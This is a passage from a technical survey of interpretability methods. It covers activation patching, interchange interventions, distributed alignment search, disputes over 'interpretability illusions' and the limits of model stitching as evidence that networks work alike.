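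DAS learned each task's directions separately, without training on swaps between tasks, so it could not simply have fitted these results. The swaps show that later layers can use a sum from either task, but not that the model computes the sums in the same way. Feucht and colleagues found evidence for that inside the MLP, where 28 neurons do the adding in all four tasks.

### Restoring and corrupting an activation

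Many patching experiments do not test a detailed algorithm. They start with a clean prompt, which the model answers correctly, and a corrupted version, which it answers incorrectly. The experimenter can then copy activations from the clean run into the corrupted run, or from the corrupted run into the clean one.

**Restoring** means running the corrupted prompt and inserting an activation from the clean run. If the correct answer returns, that activation is sufficient, given everything else in the corrupted run. **Corrupting** means running the clean prompt and inserting an activation from the corrupted run. If the model fails, the clean activation was necessary, given everything else in the clean run.

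Restoring a component in a corrupted run and corrupting it in a clean run can lead to different conclusions about whether it matters. If either of two heads can supply the answer, restoring one is enough to fix the corrupted run, but corrupting one does not harm the clean run because the other still works. If later layers need both heads, corrupting either one breaks the clean run, but restoring only one does not fix the corrupted run.

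Restoring an activation resembles a genetic rescue, and corrupting one resembles a knockout, the deletion of a gene. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a mutant in a rescue experiment usually has one known fault, while a corrupted prompt can change activations throughout the network. If restoring one activation fails, it may be because too much else is still wrong.

A knockout also removes a product, whereas corruption replaces one signal with another. If the clean prompt asks for the capital of France and the corrupted one asks for the capital of Italy, the inserted activation may push the model towards "Rome". This is more like an allele that makes a harmful protein than a null allele. Setting the activation to zero is closer to a knockout, but if the component never normally produces zero, the unusual value may itself disrupt later layers.

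Geneticists sometimes confirm a knockout by putting the same gene back. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) did something similar with attention heads in three language models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, setting the outputs of five heads to zero lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 on problems about adding and subtracting times, and by at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring the most important head's own clean activation only at the question tokens repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% when it was restored only at the answer tokens. The model apparently needs this head while processing the question.

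The head carried something about the source prompt in general, not specifically the instruction to add or subtract. To test whether it carried that instruction, Quirke copied its activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. But when the source was another subtraction prompt, the log-probability of that source's answer rose by 1.338.

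Quirke ran such transfers on eight heads or groups of heads that passed the repair test in this way, and none transferred a computation cleanly. Some heads may still carry one. The method detected known signals in two easier settings, but Quirke had no example of a head known to carry an instruction strong enough to override the one in the prompt.

### What a high score establishes

If $L$ has an IIA close to 100% for $a+b$, then across the tested inputs, the activations at $L$ play the same causal role in the network as $a+b$ plays in the algorithm. Replacing them with the activations from another input changes the output as changing $a+b$ to that input's value would. The activations from (4, 5, 6) and (3, 6, 1) should therefore be interchangeable at $L$, because both represent a sum of 9.

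The test shows that two *values* in one location are interchangeable, so two *components* can both score perfectly for the same variable without being interchangeable themselves. Suppose one head computes $a+b$ and a head in a later layer copies the result to where the network needs it. Replacing either head's output with its output on another input changes the final answer as predicted, so both could have an IIA of 100% for $a+b$. But if we put the second head's weights in the first head's place, the network would probably fail, because there would be no finished sum to copy yet.

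A high IIA also does not show how the network computed the value. The layers before $L$ might add the two numbers or look up their sum in something like a memorised table, and the swaps would give the same results.

### Exchanging the components themselves

To test whether two heads are interchangeable, an experimenter has to put one in the other's place. The simpler way is to swap their outputs on the same input, which tests whether the layers that normally use one head's output can use the other's. A weight transplant, which copies the weights instead, is a harder test because the second head then has to compute the output itself.

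If the two heads are in the same layer, trading all their weights is pointless, because a transformer layer adds up the outputs of its heads and the sum stays the same whatever the heads do. The experimenter has to copy one head over the other instead, so that the layer loses one function and runs the other twice.

The same distinction matters for whole layers. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compares copying one layer's weights over another's with exchanging the two layers' positions. Copying tests whether one layer can do the other's work, while exchanging positions tests whether their order matters. Suppose one layer adds 3 to a number and another adds 5. If they exchange positions, together they still add 8, but if we copy the first over the second, they add 6.

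Garcia measured the disruption as KL divergence, which is zero if the model's next-token predictions do not change. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying caused little disruption, with a divergence below 0.05 for 27 of the 31 pairs of neighbouring layers. In Qwen3-8B, the divergence was at least 0.10 for every pair. Trading places caused no more disruption than copying in any pair Garcia tested, as expected if it is the less demanding test.

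Garcia also used each test to choose three layers to delete. In Qwen, deleting the layers chosen by trading raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 10.2%, while deleting those chosen by copying raised it by 48.1%. In Llama, the increases were almost equal, at 40.3% and 39.1%. Researchers who call two layers "redundant" therefore need to say which test they used, because the two tests can pick out different layers.

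Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, compared heads within a layer. They switched off one head, turned the output of another up or down, and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

$$S_{i \to j} = 1 - \frac{\text{damage with head } i \text{ off and head } j \text{ rescaled}}{\text{damage with head } i \text{ off}}.$$

In a vision model, the best substitute head repaired about 37% of the damage on average, even though Chen and colleagues chose both the substitute and its strength separately for each image. Without rescaling, the best substitute repaired 12%. The best substitute also depended heavily on the image. For a given head, the substitute that most often worked best did so on only 31% of the images. Similarity between two heads in weights, outputs or attention patterns barely predicted whether one could stand in for the other.

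Even a high score would not show that two heads do the same job, because amplifying the second head's signal could push the output back towards normal through a different mechanism. In yeast, extra copies of *suc1* similarly made up for a faulty *cdc2* without doing *cdc2*'s job.

A head may also depend on the steps that prepare its input. Druzhinin (2026), in *Path-Conditioned Attention Mobility*, moved heads between nearby layers of SegFormer-B5, a vision model, and tested it on picking out people in images. Each layer rescales its input and reduces its resolution before the heads use it. Some heads kept working after the move, but performance fell sharply if they had to use the new layer's versions of these steps. When Druzhinin moved the original steps with the heads and trained the model further, 120 heads from 40 layers could run in 20 layers with no measurable loss of accuracy. Similarly,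 the human protein C3 failed among yeast proteins but worked once enough of its human partners were present.

A replacement can also come from outside the model. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) replaced heads' attention patterns, which determine how much information a head takes from each token, with patterns generated by short computer programs. Up to 30–40% of the heads could be replaced this way without significantly harming performance on other tasks. Programs meant for a different type of head did far worse, increasing perplexity more than tenfold by the time 5–10% of heads had been replaced. We know how the programs work, and a short program is unlikely to produce the pattern by the same steps as the head. In one of the models, TinyLlama-1.1B, switching heads off did no more harm than replacing their patterns until about a quarter of the heads were affected. For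 those heads, the programs' success is weak evidence that they captured what the heads do, because the model barely needed the heads.

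## Can an interchange test succeed when the account of the network is wrong?

Yes, an algorithm's predictions about swaps can come true even if the network does not usually run that algorithm. Researchers often train the alignment map until the predictions hold. This training may find a variable that the network uses, but it may also find a map that computes the answer itself, or a swap that acts through a pathway the network does not normally use.

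### When the map does the computing

DAS uses only rotations as maps, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that, for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some map then gives an IIA of 100%, provided that:

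1. The possible inputs form a list, which may be endless, as texts do.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would make the rest of the network give it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit per layer to spare.
5. The network solves the task.

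Most of these conditions are mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues also proved that transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second one, if we ignore rounding.

The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. In the network that adds $a$, $b$ and $c$, suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 7, 9). The map gives every input its own code number and writes that number into two slots, so the base might become (17, 17) and the source (42, 42). Replacing the base's first slot with the source's gives (42, 17). No input produces this pair, so whoever builds the map can choose which activation the pair turns back into.

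The builder can "confirm" that the first slot holds $a+b$ by choosing an activation that makes the network output 14 (11 + 3), or that it holds $b+c$ by choosing one that gives 17 (16 + 1). Doing this for every pair gives either hypothesis a perfect score. But the builder has to add the numbers to know which activation to choose, so the sum for each swap comes from the map.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, not that training would find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible maps, themselves neural networks, on four language models from the Pythia family. The task was indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record which name is repeated, then answers with the other name.

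The IIA reached 100% for all four models before training, when their weights were still random, even though only the two larger models ever learn this task. Guessing between the two names would give 50%. The theorem does not cover this case, because a random network does not solve the task. But a random network still produces different activations for different sentences, and some activations make it favour one name or the other. The map apparently learned to connect the activations that each sentence produces with the activations that favour a particular name.

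The largest model began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored close to 100% at every stage. The map's score therefore didn't show when the model had learned anything.

Testing on new inputs exposes some of these false successes. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but the names in them were not. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed on the random model but still worked perfectly on the trained one. The map's success on the random model seems to have depended on the names it was trained on, whereas the trained model handles names in a general way that the map could use.

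### Keeping the map linear

Once DAS has fixed the directions to swap, the base and source activations determine the result, so the rotation cannot act as a lookup table that supplies the output needed for each pair. With linear maps, the IIA of the largest Pythia model roughly followed the model's own accuracy and came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. This makes a random network a useful comparison, because a high score on a trained network is weak evidence for the account if a random network scores just as high.

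But a linear map finds only what the network stores along straight directions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. However, small recurrent networks do store variables non-linearly when they learn to repeat sequences of symbols, so a linear map could miss a variable that the network uses.

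Flexible maps have the opposite problem. On the paired comparison task from the DAS experiments, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in the first, which seemed to show where the network kept the two comparisons. Flexible maps worked almost perfectly in every layer, so the pattern disappeared. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. They find the linear results intuitively more convincing but say they cannot justify this formally.

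### Waking a dormant pathway

Linear swaps can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how a swap along a single direction can create a pathway instead of finding an existing one.

In a small version of their example, a network receives +1 or −1 and copies it to the output through a direct connection. The network also has a component with two units. The first holds the input, but this unit doesn't affect later layers. The second is 0 on every input, but if it had another value, the network would add twice that value to the output. The component therefore contributes nothing in normal use.

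Let the base be −1 and the source +1, so the component's activation is (−1, 0) on the base and (1, 0) on the source. The direct connection always carries the base value:

| What the experimenter swaps | Component after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| First unit | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Second unit | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Whole component | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | −1 + 2 = +1 |
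| Opposite diagonal, (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 − 2 = −3 |

Swapping along the diagonal gives exactly the source's output. The two activations differ by 2 in the first unit, so they differ by √2 along the diagonal. Moving the base that far adds 1 to both units. The first unit, which is *disconnected* from the output, supplies the difference between the inputs, and the second, which is normally *dormant*, turns it into a change in the output. An experimenter who saw only this swap would think the component carries the input to the output.

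Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, again on indirect object identification. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which of the two names to avoid, according to its position in the sentence, and that later heads copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to play almost no part. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position signal in that MLP and in the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads and adds to.

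They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A score of 100% means that, on average, the model no longer prefers either name, and a negative score means that it prefers the correct one even more:

| What they swapped | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
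| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

Swapping the direction in the MLP had a clear effect, although swapping the whole MLP did not. Most of this effect depended on a disconnected part of the direction, which cannot influence the output by itself. In the residual stream, removing the disconnected part made little difference. That part is only approximately disconnected, in the sense that the three main heads that copy the name take no input from it.

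Such directions are probably common in MLPs. This MLP has 3,072 units but outputs only 768 numbers, so changes along at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They tested on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, but this did not expose the problem.

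Bypass suppression in yeast is similar, because the expected effect also arrives by a route that the hypothesis did not name. For example, yeast can grow without *CDC25* if it has also lost *IRA1*. Selection makes both kinds of false success more likely, since the geneticist keeps the rare cells that grow, whatever the reason, and DAS keeps adjusting its directions until the output is right. However, the cell's new route keeps it alive from then on, while the network's dormant pathway works only during the swap.

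### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see these results as facts about how networks represent information, and they consider removing the disconnected part a bad test because it can reject a good explanation.

They make this point with the original three-unit version of the example, in which the direct connection is a third unit in the same layer. This unit carries the signal, and swapping its value from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output to 5. But part of its direction counts as disconnected, because lowering the second unit by 1 and raising the third by 2 leaves the output unchanged. When Wu and colleagues remove that part, the swap raises the output only to 1.8.

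This calculation depends on the direction's length. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues leave it short. If we rescale it to length 1, as is usual for a swap, the output is 5 again and the third unit passes. But the diagonal direction then passes too, so the test doesn't distinguish the two in this network. The test worked in the two-unit version only because we treated the direct connection as separate from the component.

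Makelov and colleagues had noticed a related problem. If we rotate the axes of the three-unit layer, the diagonal becomes the direction that carries the signal, and the other two directions become a disconnected and dormant pair. Wu and colleagues think several accounts of the network are correct in this case. Makelov and colleagues reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with other components, which they find implausible. So they disagree partly about whether an MLP is a natural part of the network or just a convenient one.

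Wu and colleagues also question the evidence. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a null result. They point out that a swap that moves a name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the preference for that name but hardly matters. But GPT-2's preference was much stronger, about 33 to 1 on average. A 46.7% reduction would lower that to about 6 to 1, a large effect for a component that is supposed to do nothing.

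Their objection to a second experiment is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues had also found directions that made a larger model, GPT-2 XL, give the wrong city for a landmark, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only return the source's answer, so its success is weak evidence about how the model stores facts.

### The dispute in 2026

Two papers from November 2026 move the argument away from disconnected directions. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue that an account is wrong because the map joins two directions the network uses for unrelated purposes, and that neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant.

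In one thought experiment, a language model chooses "is" or "are" correctly and has an added neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but affects nothing. Swapping activations along a diagonal between this neuron and the singular-plural direction would make the subject's gender control the verb. An interchange test could then support the absurd algorithm "use a singular verb for men and a plural verb for women".

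Trained models don't need the extra neuron. Sutter and colleagues trained a map for this algorithm on Pythia-1b. The map was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of only two coordinates, which can stretch them. Swapping the subject's gender then strongly shifted the model's choice of verb, even on unseen test sentences. The researchers proved that, for linear maps, such a false feature exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another can steer the output.

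The second case is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 from the units to the tens. Replacing that carry with the one from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had found no carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but a search using the slightly more flexible map found directions where the swap gave the predicted answers.

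Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions involved from the layer where the swap worked best. The model's accuracy on additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. These dimensions therefore seem hardly necessary for addition, although other components may have compensated for the loss. The map could also use the same carry information to shift the answer by amounts other than 10, even though a carry should change it only by 10.

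One response is to forbid maps that stretch vectors. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, uses only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. This restriction should make false features harder to find, but it does not rule them out, because Sutter and colleagues proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. They also have no general definition of when two directions are causally unrelated, only conditions they consider sufficient. Whether two directions are unrelated is easy to judge for gender and verb number, but much harder for the steps of a calculation.

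Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, focus on how researchers train the swap. They proved that if we split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up to approximately the effect of swapping the whole. In the two-unit example, swapping one diagonal changes the output by +2, swapping the other changes it by −2, and swapping the whole component changes it by 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts change the output in the opposite direction.

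DAS usually rewards larger effects, so it tends to choose parts whose swaps have large effects. In one test, Tanyel and Ayvaz used film reviews and the model Qwen2.5-0.5B. Swapping the learned DAS direction just before the output moved the answer about three times as far as replacing the entire review. When they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. They found the same across fourteen models.

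By this standard, even the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has an inflated effect, 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole vector. This does not rule the direction out, because Makelov and colleagues had other evidence for it, including its close match to the direction the later heads respond to. But a larger effect is not by itself better evidence that a direction carries the variable.

Whether "illusion" is the right word depends on what the explanation is for, and neither paper settles the question. Wu and colleagues are right that a swap along an unusual direction reveals something true about the network, namely how it responds to that swap. This may be enough to control the model, but a claim about how the model normally solves a task also needs evidence that it uses the same pathway when nobody intervenes.

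### Many accounts of one network

Even without a misleading map, a network may fit more than one algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in many ways. For example, a network could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or check separately for each of the two cases in which only one is true.

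Méloux and colleagues tested just two such algorithms with interchange interventions. They found 159 ways to match the algorithms to groups of neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

They also tried a method without swaps, in which they looked for circuits, which are subsets of the neurons and connections that can do the task alone, and then asked which logical step each neuron in a circuit might perform. They found 85 perfect circuits with about 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total. Most of these interpretations were incompatible, meaning they proposed different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

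The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of accounts that fit, but the number did not clearly fall further beyond four tasks. Large language models are far bigger and learn far more tasks, so it is hard to predict from these results how many accounts would fit them.

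A stricter test could also set several variables at once, but even that may not be enough. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if two models agree under all corresponding interventions, their agreement doesn't specify where the network represents each variable. An alignment has to add that information.

Having several accounts of a network is not always a problem. "The network adds the three numbers" and "the network adds the first two, then the third" can both be true, because the second only adds detail. Méloux and colleagues compare the harder cases to two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could use whichever account is more convenient.

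The possibility that a network passes the interchange test for more than one algorithm matters more when the claim is that two networks share a mechanism. Suppose two networks both pass for the same XOR algorithm, but each also passes for another algorithm. They might work in the same way, or each might follow a different one of the algorithms it fits. Both would score perfectly either way.

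## If parts of two networks can be joined, do the networks work alike?

Stitching compares two networks directly, rather than comparing one network with a proposed algorithm as interchange interventions do. It joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of the other through a small trained map. In 2025, researchers got stitching to work between networks that use entirely different information. Researchers had previously taken good performance by the combined network as a sign that the two networks had learned much the same thing.

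### How to stitch two networks

Researchers take two networks that classify images and cut each after the same layer. One network, the donor, supplies the layers before the cut, and the other, the host, supplies the layers after it (stitching papers call them the sender and the receiver). The researchers freeze the weights on both sides, put a stitching layer in between, and train only that layer, usually on labelled images, to make the combined network as accurate as possible. They then compare its accuracy on new images with that of the unmodified host.

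Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, call the difference the stitching penalty. If $D_{\text{early}}$ is the donor's part, $H_{\text{late}}$ the host's part and $s$ the stitching layer, then

$$\text{penalty} = \min_{s}\ \text{error}\left(H_{\text{late}} \circ s \circ D_{\text{early}}\right) - \text{error}(H).$$

If the host mislabels 5% of images and the best stitched network mislabels 7%, the penalty is two percentage points. If the penalty is zero or negative, the donor's layers work at least as well in the host as the host's own layers.

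Without a stitching layer, the test would fail even for two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons. Retraining all the host's late layers would make the test too lenient. When Bansal and colleagues tried this, they could not reliably tell a trained donor from a random one, so they used a linear map as the stitching layer. In an image network, this map applies the same small matrix at every position, so it can remix the donor's features but cannot combine information from different positions.

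### The original claim

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching layers to find out whether differences between separately trained image networks are "genuine or just apparent". They called the hybrids "Franken-CNNs" (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, are a common type of image network) and counted two sets of early layers as equivalent if the hybrid performed as well as the original. They already saw that the map between the donor's activations and the host's has to be simple, because the existence of some map proves little. If the donor's activations contain enough information to reconstruct the image, a map can always produce the host's activations by reconstructing the image and running the host's early layers on it.

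Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test whether good networks work alike inside or have incompatible internals. The results favoured the first view. Networks that started from different random weights could be stitched at any layer, and error on small photographs rose by at most about three percentage points. Networks trained with labels could also be stitched to networks trained without them, with error rising by up to about five points. Early layers from a network that had more units, or had trained on more data or for longer, even improved a weaker network when stitched into it.

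They also used an untrained donor with random weights to check that the stitching layer was not learning the task by itself. Its penalty was high, especially when they cut the networks at a late layer. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes the same comparison as a measure of unwanted learning.

They preferred stitching to measures that compare the geometry of activations, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. If someone appends 1,000 random numbers to every activation vector in one network, CKA falls even though the network has lost no information. A stitching layer can ignore the random numbers. But it can also ignore almost everything the donor network represents, as long as what remains is enough to produce the right labels.

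In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2022) found unexpectedly high accuracy when they stitched late layers of one network into much earlier layers of another. This was an early warning that networks whose parts can be joined might not work alike, but they still thought that two representations that can serve similar purposes must in some sense encode similar information.

### Joining colour to shape

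Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested whether networks work alike if their parts can be joined, using networks they had trained to rely on different information. They gave each handwritten digit its own background colour, so every 0 was on red, every 1 on green, and so on. A network can identify these digits from either shape or colour.

A shape network learned to classify digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, where colour was no help, and a colour network learned to classify the background colour behind random digits. On images where shape and colour matched, the shape network scored 97.8%. It scored 99.9% when its early layers were replaced with the colour network's. By the usual standard, the two networks are compatible, and the colour network's early layers are better.

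Some information about shape might have passed through the colour network, even though its training gave it no reason to use shape. Smith and colleagues therefore trained a donor on plain patches of colour and stitched it into a host that had seen only greyscale digits. They trained and tested the stitching layer only on colour patches. The stitched network classified 100% of the patches correctly, wherever they made the cut. The host's accuracy on its own digits was 99.0%. Neither the donor nor the stitching layer had seen a digit, so the donor could not have been supplying information about shape.

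An untrained donor also reached 100%, because patches of different colours are still easy to tell apart after passing through random layers. Checking against a random donor would therefore have shown that this result was misleading. The check works less well on images where shape and colour match. Random donors also beat the host's own accuracy on these images, but the colour network did better still, so a researcher could easily have concluded that it had learned something the shape network needed.

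Smith and colleagues then did without a donor. They chose a random vector for each class and made many slightly different copies of it, to imitate the activations of a network that groups its inputs neatly. They fed these into a model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and trained the stitching layer to match each group to a category. They also stitched networks trained on different kinds of data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, depending on where the donor's signal enters the host:

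| Donor and host | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final layer | Accuracy to beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise into ImageNet model | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet model into birdsong model | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| ImageNet model into stylised-image model | 58.4 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
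| Stylised-image model into ImageNet model | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

The 76.1% is the host's accuracy on photographs, while the other figures show how often the stitched network put noise vectors in the right group, which is an easier task. The first row therefore doesn't mean that noise helps the model recognise photographs. The usual test still counts the result as a success, because it requires only that the stitched network do at least as well as the host.

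The birdsong host had learned to identify ten kinds of bird from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. Its donor had learned from ImageNet photographs, and the stitched network had to sort photographs from ten categories using the host's ten bird outputs. The stitched network beat the host's accuracy only when the donor's signal entered at the host's final layer. Little of the host's computation remained at that point, so this result is weaker evidence than the colour experiments.

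In another experiment, Smith and colleagues stitched a digit network to itself but moved all the labels up by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. The stitched network learned the new labels, with full accuracy when they made the cut late in the network. To the late layers, the stitched signal from a 7 must have looked like an 8. **A successful stitch therefore doesn't show that the host receives anything like the activation it would have produced from the same image.**

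The problem affects autoencoders as well as classifiers. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an image and a decoder that reconstructs it. When Smith and colleagues stitched an encoder for pictures of clothes to a decoder for handwritten digits, the combined network turned pictures of clothes into recognisable digits.

### Why clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues think these stitches worked largely because the donor's activations formed well-separated clusters, one for each class. The stitching layer only has to map each cluster to activations that the host assigns to the right class, so it can work regardless of how the donor sorted the inputs.

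Linear algebra explains why such a simple layer can do this. Let $c_1, \dots, c_{10}$ be the centres of the donor's ten clusters, and let $t_1, \dots, t_{10}$ be activations for which the host gives the ten answers. If no centre is a weighted sum of the others, there is always a matrix $W$ with

$$W c_i = t_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

This is true for any targets in any order, which is how a 7 can become an 8. If the clusters are tight, nearby points also end up close to the right target. The layers used for images are more restricted, because they apply one small matrix at every position, but they are apparently flexible enough in many cases.

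Smith and colleagues supported this explanation by spreading out the noise clusters and stitching them into a digit network that scored 98% on its own task. Accuracy fell from 99.7% with a moderate spread to 96.0% with twice that spread. Pure noise could therefore pass or fail the test, depending on how much the clusters overlapped.

Weakening the stitching layer by penalising large weights did not make the test separate like networks from unlike ones. With a mild penalty, a colour network could still be stitched into a digit network with an accuracy of at least 99.9%. Stronger penalties often prevented this, but they also prevented the colour network from being stitched into itself.

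Some stitches failed. Stylised ImageNet replaces the texture of each photograph with that of a painting, so networks trained on it have to rely more on shape. A donor trained on these images never came close to 76.1% when stitched into the ordinary ImageNet model (last row of the table). The stitch in the other direction worked from the third block on, so the failure may not reflect a real difference between texture and shape. Smith and colleagues suspect that the donor didn't separate its classes well enough. A stitch may also fail because the training did not find a suitable map, so they think neither success nor failure shows whether two networks represent the same information.

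They also question whether stitching can show which of two networks has the better layers. On images where shape and colour match, stitching in the colour-patch network's early layers raised the shape network's accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%, and stitching in the shape network's early layers raised the colour-patch network's from 68.6% to 98.5%. If higher accuracy meant better layers, each set would be better than the other. Even stitching the shape network into itself raised its accuracy to 99.5%, so the stitching layer must be doing more than translating.

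The good stitching results in the 2021 experiments are weak evidence that the networks learned similar features, because we would expect those results either way. Two networks trained on the same photographs from different random starts may well learn similar features, and nothing here proves that these networks didn't.

### Matching the host's own activations

One possible fix is to stop training the stitching layer on the task. In direct matching, researchers run the same input through both networks and, without using labels, choose the map that brings the donor's activation as close as possible to the host's. They then measure how well the stitched network classifies.

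Balogh and Jelasity (2025), in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared the two methods on an easy test. Given one layer of a network, each method had to pick the most similar layer in the same network, which should be the layer itself. The researchers trained ten convolutional networks with eight blocks each and ten transformers with twelve. Task-trained stitching picked the right layer 64% of the time in the convolutional networks and 24% of the time in the transformers, while direct matching was right every time.

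In one convolutional network, a stitching layer fed the output of the last block into the second block. An image then passed through all eight blocks and through the last seven again. The network was about as accurate as before, so its first and last blocks scored as almost perfectly similar under task-trained stitching.

To see how this was possible, Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to tell a layer's normal activations from unusual ones. In this example, the detectors perfectly separated the stitched activations from those the host normally has after its first block. In most other cases too, the task-trained layer produced activations that the host never produces itself but that still lead it to the right answer. This resembles the dormant pathways of the last section. When direct matching gave a high score, the stitched activations looked normal.

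Direct matching did less well at identifying which layers correspond in separate networks. In the convolutional networks it was right 66% of the time, compared with 35% for task-trained stitching. In the transformers the figures were 12% and 10%, hardly better than the 8% expected from guessing. The corresponding layers of two transformers may not be each other's closest match, which would make this a poor test for them.

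Balogh and Jelasity still think task-trained stitching can provide evidence that two representations are *not* similar. If the host doesn't work even when the map is allowed to produce strange activations, the donor probably lacks something the host needs. This view is more optimistic than that of Smith and colleagues, and it depends on how sure we can be that the training would have found a good map if one existed.

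### Images that only the donor confuses

Direct matching compares the networks only on ordinary images, so it can miss differences in what they detect. If colour and shape always go together in those images, a colour detector and a shape detector will respond to the same images, and a linear map can often turn one detector's responses into the other's.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, look for images on which such networks would behave differently. They start with a training image and an image of random noise, then gradually change the noise until the donor's layers before the cut give almost the same activation for both. The resulting image may be unrecognizable to a human.

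They make such an image for every training image and train the stitching layer on these alone, with the host's own response to them as the target. Then they test the stitched network on ordinary images. Suppose the donor recognises cats by a single coloured pixel added to every photograph of a cat. The image made from such a photograph will contain whatever triggers the donor's response to the pixel, but probably no cat. The host, which responds to the cats themselves, will give some other output, and the stitching layer will learn to map the donor's "cat" activation to that output. The stitched network will therefore misclassify real cats. If the donor and the host rely on the same features, the new images will contain those features, and the stitch should work.

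Athanasiadis and colleagues tested this on a host trained to recognise ten kinds of object. One donor was the host itself. Another had started from different random weights, a third had learned most of its features without labels, and a fourth had relied on added pixels. With both ordinary stitching and direct matching, even the fourth donor seemed very similar to the host in the deep layers. With the new images, that donor's agreement with the host quickly fell to chance. The other donors lost less, in the expected order.

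The method also helped when neither network had learned the misleading cue. In this test, the donor had been trained on ImageNet categories. The cue was a set of added pixels that matched the labels, and it appeared only in the images used to train the stitching layer. Ordinary stitching layers learned to use these pixels, much as the layer in the colour-patch experiment learned to use colour. Training on the new images greatly reduced their reliance on the pixels, often to almost nothing.

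Earlier stitching results had suggested that robust networks, which are trained on images altered to fool them, are similar to ordinary networks. But Athanasiadis and colleagues found clear differences between the two kinds. They also found that two robust networks were more alike than any other pair.

The new images are very unnatural, so two networks might use the same features on every photograph they are ever given and still respond differently to altered noise. This may be why a network that differed from the host only in its random start also lost some similarity. A high score is therefore more informative than a low one. The repair also depends on using the host's own responses as targets. When Athanasiadis and colleagues trained on the true labels instead, the pixel-based donor still looked similar. They tested only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that nobody has an independent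 measure of true similarity to check the results against.

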